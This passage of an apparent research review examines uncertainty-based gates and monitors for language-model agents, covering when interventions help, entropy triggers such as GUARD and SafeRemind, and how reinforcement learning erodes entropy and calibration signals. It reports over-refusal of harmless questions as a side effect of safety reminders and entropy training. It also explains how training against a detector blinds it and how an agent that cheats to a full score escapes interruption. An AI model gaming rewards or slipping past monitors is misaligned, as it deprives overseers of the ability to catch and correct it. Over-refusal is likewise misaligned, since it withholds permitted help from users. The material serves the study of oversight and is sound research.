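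In the running example, suppose a held-out monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% reads only the outputs that the gate has passed, and that its errors are independent of the gate's. While the gate works, the monitor catches 9 of the 10 misses and raises 98 false alarms, for 107 alarms in total. After the gate's TPR falls to 30%, the monitor catches 63 of the 70 misses, and its alarms rise to 161. That increase is well beyond chance, and the team would see it without reading thousands of harmless outputs. If the training has also cut the monitor's TPR on those misses to 20%, it catches only 14 of them and raises 112 alarms in total, which is too close to 107 to reveal the gate's failure.

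Developers could measure this dependence by training a model against one detector, then testing how much worse the held-out detectors become at catching the behaviour that remains. If a team keeps changing its training until a held-out detector stops flagging anything, it has begun to select on that detector and will need another one.

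## Measurements without pressure: does uncertainty show when to intervene?

Judging whether training has damaged a signal requires knowing how well the signal worked before training. By the rule given earlier, intervening is worthwhile when p·e·L > C, so a gate needs information about both p, the probability of harm, and e, the share of the harm that the intervention averts. Research on uncertainty has mostly measured how well signals predict p. Studies that also measure the effect of intervening have found much less encouraging results.

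### Intervening at every step

Li and colleagues measured this effect by intervening at every step except the last in 1,864 completed runs. They returned to each step four times, each time inserting a different one of the four messages described earlier, such as a critic's feedback or advice based on past failures, and let the agent continue to the end. The agents were two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, working on three benchmarks. In AppWorld an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, in ALFWorld it does household tasks in a text-based world, and in WebShop it buys a product from a simulated store.

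This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, which they call the stepwise outcome table. Each entry is

Δ = (final score with the intervention) − (final score without it).

If a critic's message at step 5 raises a WebShop run's score from 0.4 to 1, the entry for that step and message is 0.6. Ordinary logs can't provide these numbers because they record only what happened after the action actually taken.

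At every step, the researchers also computed 14 uncertainty estimators from the agent's token probabilities. Some use the probability of the tokens the agent chose, and others use token entropy or related measures of spread. Others measure how much the context raised the probability of the action, and two are versions of P(True). The probability and entropy measures required no extra computation. P(True) required Gemma to read 33 more tokens per step if the earlier context was still in memory and about 7,600 if it wasn't, which is as many as the agent's own step required. Li and colleagues left out semantic entropy because of the computation it requires.

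### Finding failures and finding the right step

On AppWorld, a classifier that combined all 14 estimators over a finished run separated failures from successes with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. Uncertainty therefore contains some information about failure. But each agent attempted each task only once, so its failed and successful runs always come from different tasks. A classifier can do well just by separating hard tasks from easy ones.

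Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested for this problem in coding agents, using predictors that read the text of unfinished runs instead of internal signals. The predictors reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models had failed the same task reached 0.92. Among runs on the same task, knowing which model had produced each run was more informative (0.72) than the predictors (0.60 to 0.61). Once Shi and Assunção accounted for the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model, reading the run added nothing measurable.

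The distinction matters because different failures need different remedies. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the two are equally common. A score based only on whether a task is hard predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.90. But the failures it flags are all on hard tasks, where a second attempt would succeed only 10% of the time. It misses the failures on easy tasks, 90% of which a second attempt would fix.

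It is unclear how far this criticism applies to signals from inside the model. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) mentions a system that generated far fewer tokens by using activation probes to abandon agent runs early. This result doesn't settle the question, because abandoning a run on an impossible task saves tokens whether or not the probe has detected anything about that attempt.

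Comparing steps within a single run avoids the problem, since the task and the model stay the same. Li and colleagues ranked the estimators by how well they detected failed runs, and again by how well they identified the steps where an intervention would help. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). The estimators that best detected failures were not the best at identifying when to intervene, and for Qwen they tended to be among the worse ones.

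P(True) is the clearest example. It was one of the weakest failure detectors for Gemma and did worse than guessing for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.44, but it was the most consistent indicator of where an intervention would help, for all four messages and both agents. It was still a poor indicator. For the advice message, its within-run correlation with the measured benefit had a median of only 0.15, and every estimator ranked the steps in the wrong direction in at least a quarter of the runs.

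One problem is that there may be no single right step at which to intervene. The four messages gave moderately consistent results for which runs were recoverable, but their rankings of the steps within a run correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19. For Gemma, higher token entropy was associated with more benefit from one message and less from another.

### The damage to successful runs

All four messages lowered the average score when used to intervene at a random step of a successful AppWorld run, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Each run scores either 0 or 1, so the most damaging message made about one in seven of Gemma's successful runs fail, and about one in three of Qwen's.

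Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple way to set this damage against the benefit. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails by itself, r the share of those failures that the intervention system rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the system could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of its tasks. This agent failed 89%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. With the same rates, an agent that failed half its tasks would lose 22 points.

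These interventions came from a small separate model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When Vasudev and colleagues connected it to an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1, the agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark fell from 64% to about 38%. Two other agents lost little or nothing with the best version of the same system. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect failure prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points, because the agents were bad at using corrections mid-task. The same limit would apply to a better internal signal.

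### Training a monitor on the value of intervening

The rule p·e·L > C treats e as constant, but cases with the same p can have very different values of e. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this on ALFWorld by replaying runs up to a given point and then trying three options: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Changing the threshold cannot separate these two groups, because they are mixed together throughout the upper range of the score.

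Better calibration doesn't help either. A standard correction reduced the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, and the decisions based on it were no better. The correction changes the numbers but keeps their order. If three cases move from 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, any division that a threshold can make after the correction was already available before it. (Calibration still matters for a threshold computed from costs, but it can't add information that the score lacks.)

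Changing what the monitor learned to predict did help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues measured regret, the average gap between the results of the chosen action and the best one. With the same inputs and kind of model, a monitor that learned to predict failure had a regret of 0.51, while one that learned to predict the result of handing over had a regret of 0.09. These figures assume an ideal expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when asked, the success rate was 37% when predicted failure triggered the handover and 45% with a monitor trained on the results of each action. The latter also handed over less often, in 35% of runs instead of 48%. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

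Li and colleagues apply the same idea to internal signals. Their monitor, called Value of Steering, takes the 14 estimators and the step number as inputs and learns to predict Δ from the stepwise outcome table. For a given message, its estimate at step t is

V(t) = E[Δ | the uncertainty scores].

An offline version finds the step with the highest V in a finished run and rolls the run back to that step if V reaches a threshold τ. An online version intervenes during the run, at the first step where V reaches τ.

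The researchers set the threshold τ from a harm budget, the share of successful runs that the monitor may disturb. Suppose the training data contain 200 successful runs and the budget is 10%. For each of these runs, the researchers find the highest V at any step, using a version of the monitor that was not trained on that run. They then set τ so that only 20 of the 200 highest values reach it. This caps the false positive rate, counted per run. They tried budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and kept the one that scored best on the training runs. The cap is approximate because the final monitor is retrained on all the training data and new runs may differ.

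The table gives the results in each benchmark's own metric, as percentages.

| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Monitor, offline | Monitor, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

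The monitor improved on the unassisted agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. It also beat the strongest of five existing uncertainty triggers in 11 of them, by 2.9 points on average across all 12. The 7.8 average slightly overstates the typical gain, because the two settings with Qwen on ALFWorld account for nearly half of the total, and the other ten average 4.9. Intervening in every run already raised Qwen's ALFWorld score from 52.5 to 69.0, so most of the online gain there came from the advice itself and little from its timing. But on AppWorld, intervening in every run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points, and the monitor helped mainly by avoiding that loss.

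Another check was to rewind a run to the same step and let it continue without a message, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by itself. After subtracting this effect, the monitor was still the best policy in 10 of the 12 settings, but the online gain for Qwen on AppWorld disappeared.

Li and colleagues also trained the monitor on other targets, using Gemma on AppWorld. Offline, a monitor trained to predict failure scored 69.3, barely above no intervention, while one trained on measured outcomes scored 73.4. Online, the scores were 72.5 and 73.6, a gap smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. The online result is the relevant one for a safety gate that has to act before harm is done, so the evidence that measured outcomes are a better target for such a gate is weaker than the offline figures suggest.

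In recoverable runs, intervening helped most in the middle of the run, although the first step that a judge labelled wrong tended to come in the last third. Interventions at steps judged correct even helped more than those at steps judged incorrect.

No single family of signals was enough either. P(True) was the best family in nine of the 12 settings. Token probabilities, which many existing triggers use, fell short of the best monitor by 2.7 points on average. A monitor with all 14 estimators was never more than 1.2 points below the best. Confidence the agent stated in words was much less useful, since Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps.

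The stepwise outcome table applies to only one agent, one benchmark and one set of interventions, and building it requires rerunning the agent thousands of times. If further training changes how the agent responds to corrections, the table will be out of date even if the uncertainty signals have not changed.

### Acting on high entropy or on low entropy

Two methods use almost the same signal to decide when to intervene, but in opposite directions. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes GUARD, which intervenes when entropy rises. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes SafeRemind, which intervenes when entropy is low.

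| | GUARD | SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Entropy of the first token after a paragraph break | Entropy of the first token after a line break |
| Condition | Above the 90th percentile of the run so far | Below 0.5 |
| Action | Tries three short continuations and keeps one | Inserts a reminder to consider whether the request is harmful |
| Aim | Correct answers in mathematics, code and science | Safe answers to harmful requests |

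Zhu and colleagues studied the written reasoning of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on competition mathematics. Another model, with human checks, labelled each paragraph as valid or invalid. More than 85% of the transitions from valid to invalid reasoning happened in the first 30% of the text, and average entropy rose sharply in the paragraph where the error began. When the researchers restarted failed attempts from the last valid paragraph, more than 20% could still reach the right answer.

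When GUARD detects a spike, it generates three continuations of 200 tokens. One is the model's normal continuation, one starts with "Wait," and one starts with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. Once the model has used 80% of its token allowance, GUARD stops branching, and if the model is about to write "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. Over eight benchmarks, GUARD raised average accuracy from 36.2% to 45.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 51.3% to 59.8% for a 7-billion one, and from 61.8% to 71.3% for a 32-billion one.

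Most of this gain depends on the rule for ending long reasoning, which doesn't use entropy. Without that rule, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the unassisted model. The evidence for the entropy trigger is also indirect, because Zhu and colleagues observed spikes in the average entropy of a whole paragraph, while GUARD uses the entropy of a single token. Testing a version that branches at randomly chosen paragraph breaks would show whether the timing matters.

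Kim and colleagues studied 87 responses by one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to harmful requests. They had another model label each paragraph of the reasoning as harmful, safe, neutral, or a question about whether the request was acceptable. Such questions were common in responses that ended safely but rare in the others. Entropy averaged 1.296 just before these questions and 1.473 just before other paragraphs (p = 0.032). Kim and colleagues conclude that low entropy marks moments when the model has committed to a line of reasoning, and that this is when to insert a reminder.

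That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The difference is modest, and entropy was about the same before harmful paragraphs (1.451) as before safe ones (1.482), so it barely predicted whether the reasoning was about to become harmful. And if a model already tends to question itself when entropy is low, it may need a reminder least at those moments.

SafeRemind, which inserts a reminder into the reasoning selectively, did work as an intervention. On a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, it raised the share of responses that a safety classifier accepted from 53% to 90%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless questions from 4.4% to 19.2% and lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 88.4% to 86.2%. Always inserting the reminder made 100% of responses safe by the same measure but had larger side effects, with a refusal rate of 31.6% on harmless questions and mathematics accuracy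 of 79.6%.

However, it made little difference whether the selection used low or high entropy. Kim and colleagues tried the opposite rule as well:

| When the reminder appears | Safe responses | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 4.4% |
| Entropy below 0.5 | 90% | 19.2% |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 90% | 24.4% |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 86% | 18.4% |

The rules "below 0.5" and "above 1.0" select completely different moments, yet their results differ by only four harmful requests out of 100 and two harmless questions out of 250, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit probably comes from the reminder's content and from not inserting it everywhere.

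The two papers are therefore compatible. Both measure entropy at nearly the same point in the text, but they relate it to different events. Errors in mathematics can start at high entropy, while spontaneous questions about safety start at low entropy. The papers also set their thresholds differently. GUARD compares each value with the rest of the same run, so some moments will exceed the threshold even in a flawless run. This can help to choose where to intervene, but it is little help in deciding whether to intervene at all. SafeRemind's fixed threshold could in principle trigger no interventions in a run, but it is more likely to fail if training changes the general level of entropy, as ordinary training often does.

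A larger comparison suggests that neither high nor low uncertainty is a sign, in general, that extra computation will help. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between token entropy and the benefit of extra computation, such as trying out several actions before choosing one. Across six kinds of task and three models, the correlation ranged from −0.35 to +0.43. On a fact-checking task, it was −0.16 for one model and +0.43 for another. In settings where the signal was strong, a gate that assumed the wrong direction of correlation lowered success rates by 23 to 37 points, leaving the agent worse off than with no gate.

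Their explanation is that entropy can be high for two reasons. An agent may have several good options, in which case comparing them helps. Or it may lack the information it needs, in which case more computation just elaborates on bad guesses. If q is the share of situations of the second kind, and b and a are the strengths of the positive and negative relationships, the overall correlation is roughly

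b − (a + b)·q.

With a = b = 0.4, the correlation is +0.2 when a quarter of the situations lack information and −0.2 when three quarters do. The share of situations that lack information depends on what the model already knows, which would explain why the correlation can have opposite signs in two models on the same task. Training could also reverse the sign for a single model by teaching it something new. Entropy would still measure spread accurately, but a gate built on the old correlation would trigger interventions at the wrong times.

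### Evidence from the layers

Li and colleagues tested 14 estimators, but none compares one layer with another, so their study cannot show whether layer agreement would do better. Most measurements of layer agreement come from research on factual errors, where, as described earlier, it was usually only weakly related to correctness.

One set of experiments did use differences between layers to change a model's output. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* includes tests of DoLa, an earlier method that compares the final layer's predictions with those of earlier layers and favours tokens that become more probable by the final layer. Across two small models and four reasoning benchmarks, DoLa improved accuracy in four of the eight cases, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. The changes ranged from a gain of 2.2 points to a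 loss of 6.3.

The paper's own method, USteer, uses the confidence at individual layers and not their agreement. At a given layer, it decodes the most likely next token and measures how closely the activation vector x points in the direction that the output matrix associates with that token. Call this score g. USteer then moves the activations a small distance in the direction that raises g fastest:

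x ← x + α·∇g/‖∇g‖.

It does this in the last few layers before the final one, at every token, so it is not a gate. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by between 0.4 points (one question out of 254) and 4.8 points, with very little added delay.

USteer also optimises a signal directly, though mildly. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it pushes the activations along the gradient of a confidence score, much as training against a probe would. Here a small push made answers slightly more accurate, which fits the theoretical expectation that light pressure on an imperfect measure can help. But after the push, a high g partly reflects the steering, so a gate could no longer treat it as independent evidence that the answer is right.

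Both methods target wrong answers, and neither uses the layers to decide whether to run a safety check. Little evidence supports using layer agreement as a safety trigger, and none of it favors that signal over token entropy or P(True).

### Mistakes and misconduct

Nearly all these measurements concern agents that were trying to do a task and failed. SafeRemind comes closest to safety, but it deals with users who make harmful requests, not with a model that deceives its users or works against its instructions. As explained earlier, entropy may be low when a model does either of these.

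The harm budget protects successful runs, but the benchmark's score determines which runs count as successful. A run in which the agent cheats its way to a full score would therefore count, and its Δ can only be zero or negative. A monitor trained on such data would learn that interrupting the cheating does no good and may do harm, and the budget would then be set to leave most such runs uninterrupted.

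Developers could use the same procedure to estimate how much misconduct an intervention would prevent at each step, by replacing the task score with one that subtracts points for misconduct. But this would require many runs in which an agent really misbehaves, an environment where researchers can safely replay them, and a reliable way to recognise the misbehaviour. As with audits, deception that leaves little evidence would be the hardest to recognise.

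## Observations of ordinary training: how entropy and calibration change

Most of the measurements in the last section came from models whose weights stayed fixed, but developers often keep training their models. A common method is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model attempts mathematics or programming problems and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. This training does not reward low entropy, but entropy usually falls, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

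### Why rewarding right answers lowers entropy

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, though many versions also divide by the standard deviation. If two responses out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so without that division the right ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.

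Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, work out what this does to a single token. Let π(v) be the probability of token v and A the advantage. If the model wrote v, the update pushes v's score (the number that goes into the softmax) by an amount proportional to

A · (1 − π(v)),

and pushes the score of each token w that it could have written instead by −A · π(w). A positive advantage therefore raises the written token and lowers the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse. Models mostly write tokens that were already probable, so Jin and colleagues conclude that positive advantages concentrate probability and drive the fall in entropy.

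This argument is incomplete. If the choice of token made no difference to the reward, the many small boosts to a common token and the few large boosts to a rare one would cancel on average. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the change in entropy depends on how the advantage correlates with the token's log probability. Entropy falls when the tokens the model already favoured earn more reward.

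Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first leads to a right answer. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. On average, each token's score changes by the learning rate times π(v)·A(v). With an unrealistically large learning rate of 0.5, one update changes the probabilities to about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09, and the entropy falls from 1.16 bits to 1.08. If only the rarest token led to a right answer, the entropy would at first rise slightly, to 1.18 bits. A model that is already fairly good at mathematics will mostly be in the first situation.

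The reward does not restore variety once it is lost. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, point out that a model earns the maximum reward by always writing the same correct response. Spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward.

The sharpening can also affect text that the training didn't cover. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared final-layer activations from unrelated prompts and responses and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.61 in one small model and 0.66 in another (1 means the same direction). When these vectors point in similar directions, an update that raises a token's score in one context tends to raise it in others. When Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, its entropy also fell on general instruction-following prompts,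 though by less.

### How far entropy falls

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on about 17,000 problems. Before training, the model's average token entropy was about 0.37 and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 20.4%. The table gives both figures after training.

| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch of responses | 0.118 | 44.1% |
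| GRPO, two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| GRPO, with entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Tokens with positive or zero advantage only | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Tokens with negative or zero advantage only | 0.884 | 42.7% |

The last two rows support the explanation in terms of positive advantages. More important for a gate, all six models are about equally accurate even though their entropies differ by a factor of 60. The overall level of entropy is therefore almost useless for estimating how often a trained model is wrong. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) similarly reports that models with very different entropy trajectories show no consistent order of accuracy. The choice of training problems also affects entropy. When Jin and colleagues trained on 616 similar problems instead of the full set, the final entropy was 0.024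 instead of 0.118, with accuracy at 45.1%.

Some of the reported entropy collapse may come from rounding. GRPO and its relatives limit how far a token's probability can move by stopping the update once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log probabilities to the 16-bit format bfloat16 before it computes this ratio. Near a log probability of −10, which is typical of a rare token, the format has steps of about 0.06, so the probability appears to move in jumps of about 6%. They prove that the rounding biases the ratio upwards. This bias favours lower entropy because rewarded tokens reach the upper limit too early, which holds back rare ones, and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late.

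When Petrenko and colleagues removed this rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, the result of one experiment reversed. An agent trained on AppWorld with DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose limits favour rare tokens, had lost entropy before the fix and gained it afterwards. The researchers suggest that rounding caused some published cases of entropy collapse. It can't explain all of them, because the theorem about advantages and log probabilities also holds in exact arithmetic. The reversal means that a developer who changes only the number format or the training software should recheck the gate's threshold.

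### When a fixed threshold stops firing

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are wrong, and a gate flags any answer whose average token entropy is at least 0.5 bits. It flags 42% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Further training then cuts every answer's entropy to a tenth of its earlier value, and the number of wrong answers falls to 1,900. Every answer's entropy was below 5 bits before this training, so all are now below 0.5 bits and the gate flags none of them.

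| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, threshold 0.5 | 840 of 2,000 | 800 of 8,000 |
| After training, threshold 0.5 | 0 of 1,900 | 0 of 8,100 |
| After training, threshold 0.05 | 798 of 1,900 | 810 of 8,100 |
| After training that also destroyed the ranking, new threshold | 247 of 1,900 | 810 of 8,100 |

In the third row, a new threshold fully restores the gate's performance. Training changed the scale of the signal but not the order of the answers, so the AUROC is unchanged (about 0.78, if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width).

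In the last row, training has also mixed up the order, which no choice of threshold can fix, and the AUROC has fallen to 0.54. The developer can still choose a threshold that flags 10% of the right answers, but it now catches only 13% of the wrong ones. About 23% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so flagging answers at random would work nearly as well.

A developer can correct a change of scale without any labels, for example by always flagging the 16% of answers with the highest entropy. That rule would have kept the gate working in the third row. It would also have hidden the failure in the last row, because the number of alarms would have stayed the same. To check whether the ranking still holds, the developer needs a sample of answers marked right or wrong.

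Training can also shift the scale of entropy by different amounts for different topics. If entropy falls to a tenth of its earlier value for mathematical answers but only to half for legal ones, a single new threshold will flag mostly legal answers, even if the ranking within each topic is unchanged. Separate thresholds would solve this if the gate can classify answers by topic.

### Whether the ranking survives

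Jin and colleagues compared the average log probability per token in right and wrong responses. Before training, the right responses had the higher average. GRPO narrowed the gap between the two averages and raised both, so the model became more confident whether or not it was right. The researchers also added an entropy term to the training objective. With a coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, both effects were stronger. They were weaker at 0.001 and weaker still at 0.002. This pattern makes it more likely that the loss of entropy and the overconfidence are connected.

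They interpret the narrower gap as a loss of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A change of scale alone would also narrow the gap, so researchers have to measure the ranking directly.

Ma and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO training. Its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A check triggered by confidence below 0.9 would therefore run much less often after training. But the AUROC, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, fell only from 0.776 to 0.749. (The paper's summary gives the starting figure as 0.796, which does not match its five benchmark results.) If the scores were normally distributed, this would lower the TPR at a 10% FPR from about 42% to 37%. On three programming benchmarks the AUROC rose, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. For this model,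 resetting the threshold would restore most of the check's performance.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. When they compared right and wrong responses to the same question, the AUROC fell steadily during GRPO while accuracy rose. On AIME 2025 competition problems, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at an AUROC of 0.63 and the 7-billion-parameter model at 0.54.

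Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies compare answers. Ma and colleagues appear to pool answers to different questions, so their AUROC may partly reflect how hard each question is, as with the failure predictors in the last section. After this training, a model's confidence may still show which questions are hard but barely show which of several attempts at a question is right. If so, a gate that decides which questions to send to a person would degrade less than one that picks out bad attempts.

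Wang and colleagues also explain why GRPO doesn't necessarily preserve the ranking. They prove that, to a first approximation, its updates increase the average gap between right and wrong responses to the same question, where the gap is the right response's average log probability minus the wrong one's. But the ranking can get worse even as the average gap grows. For example, if three pairs each have a gap of 0.2, the average is 0.2 and all three are in the right order. If the gaps change to 2, −0.1 and −0.1, the average rises to 0.6, but two of the pairs are now in the wrong order. GRPO may therefore improve the ranking but isn't guaranteed to, which is consistent with the improvement that Ma and colleagues saw in programming.

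The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to minimise

log(1 + exp(−gap/τ)),

where τ sets how quickly the loss levels off. Once a pair is well ordered, widening its gap gains almost nothing, so training concentrates on the pairs in the wrong order. They also discard responses where the original model's confidence suggests a lucky guess or a near miss. On AIME 2025 this raised the AUROC to 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger one, with accuracy about the same as GRPO's.

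This method directly optimises an internal signal, and the signal improves because the labels show which responses should get more confidence and which should get less. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar gain from training a model to express uncertainty that matches calibrated, entropy-based targets. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82, and calibration error fell from 42% to 7%.

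### What calibration errors add

If a threshold is computed from how bad each type of error would be, the probabilities themselves must also be right. The standard measure of this is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the differences between each group's average confidence and its accuracy.

Calibration error can fall while overconfidence gets worse. In the mathematics experiments of Ma and colleagues, GRPO raised accuracy from 49.0% to 60.4% and lowered calibration error from 0.311 to 0.248. When they counted only the groups where confidence exceeded accuracy, the error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question after training with checkable rewards. It looked well calibrated on one benchmark only because its accuracy there was high. A model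 that always states 92% confidence and is right 92% of the time has no calibration error, but a gate could not use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty preserves calibration. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and evaluated its calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one, which is closer to semantic entropy than to token entropy.

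| | Calibration error | TruthfulQA accuracy | Mathematics, best of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.102 | 48.9% | 41.0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.210 | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.125 | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| GRPO with the modified penalty | 0.132 | 46.5% | 60.0% |

The ordinary penalty preserved most of the calibration but lost half of the gain in mathematics. It is very large when training raises the probability of tokens that were improbable under the original model. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio, here about 6.2. The modified penalty compares the trained model with a mixture of 80% the trained model and 20% the original, so this logarithm can't exceed 0.22, but large reductions in probability are still heavily penalized. It kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics, with almost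 the same calibration error as the ordinary penalty. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the error rose from 0.089 to 0.145 without a penalty, but was 0.095 with the ordinary penalty and 0.086 with the modified one.

Li, Cao and colleagues attribute the unconstrained model's calibration error to collapsing entropy and overconfidence. Token entropy did fall to almost zero in that run, but accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell by 13.9 points, more than the 10.8-point rise in calibration error. Calibration error could have risen just as much if the model's confidence had not changed and it had only become wrong more often. A threshold computed from costs would be equally misplaced in either case.

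Training can also make a model underconfident. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained only on wrong responses, without a penalty, the model became unsure even of its correct answers, and the calibration error reached 0.242. An entropy gate on such a model would probably raise too many alarms.

### Rewarding a model's own confidence

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewards low entropy itself, without any labels, to make models refuse harmful requests. In all the cases above, entropy changed as a side effect or labels guided the training.

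Shen and colleagues base their argument on an entropy gap between safe and harmful responses. They gave four open models 1,000 prompts designed to get round the models' refusals. Average token entropy was 0.477 for safe responses and 1.161 for harmful ones in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.651 and 1.016 in Qwen2.5-7B. The other two models had gaps of about 0.5. Shen and colleagues explain that safety training reinforces a small set of refusals until the model produces them with great confidence. A prompt that steers the model away from those refusals leads it into less familiar text, where many continuations are plausible.

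During training, the model writes several responses to each prompt. Each response's reward is the negative of its average token entropy, and GRPO reinforces the responses with above-average reward. If most of the confident responses are refusals, the model learns to refuse more often. A KL penalty limits how far the model drifts. The researchers used 15,000 prompts, with no labels for harmful responses and no separate reward model.

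As intended, the method raised the share of attacks that the models resisted. Averaged over 20 kinds of attack, it rose from 84.3% to 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.8% to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on most tests of general ability changed little. Two control experiments on Llama-3.1-8B support the explanation. Rewarding high entropy lowered the share to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. A very weak KL penalty gave slightly more resistance (99.7%) but lowered the score on a test of general reasoning by 5.6 points. Shen and colleagues also found that the model sometimes refused harmless questions late in training, and they warn against pushing entropy too low.

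Entropy fell quickly and steadily throughout training, so a threshold set beforehand would probably stop triggering safety checks. Training could also make entropy worse at ranking harmful responses above safe ones, because the reward depends only on confidence, not content. Before training, the entropy gap between harmful and safe responses corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 for Llama-3.2-3B, if the scores are bell-shaped. A random harmful response would then have lower entropy than a random safe one about a quarter of the time in the first model and a third in the second.

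Suppose the model writes eight responses to one prompt: six harmful responses with an entropy of 0.4 and two refusals with an entropy of 0.6. The average is 0.45, so training reinforces the harmful responses and discourages the refusals. This must have been uncommon across all prompts, because the models became safer. But where it happened, the model would still give harmful responses confidently, and a gate triggered by high entropy would miss them. This prediction is based on the form of the reward, and testing it would require comparing the entropies of safe and harmful responses after training.

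Training could still be worthwhile even if it made the trigger useless. Out of 1,000 such attempts, Llama-3.1-8B would produce about 157 harmful responses before training and 9 after it. An entropy gate on the original model, set to flag 10% of safe responses, would catch about 39% of the 157 and miss about 95. The trained model would be far safer against these attacks, even without a gate.

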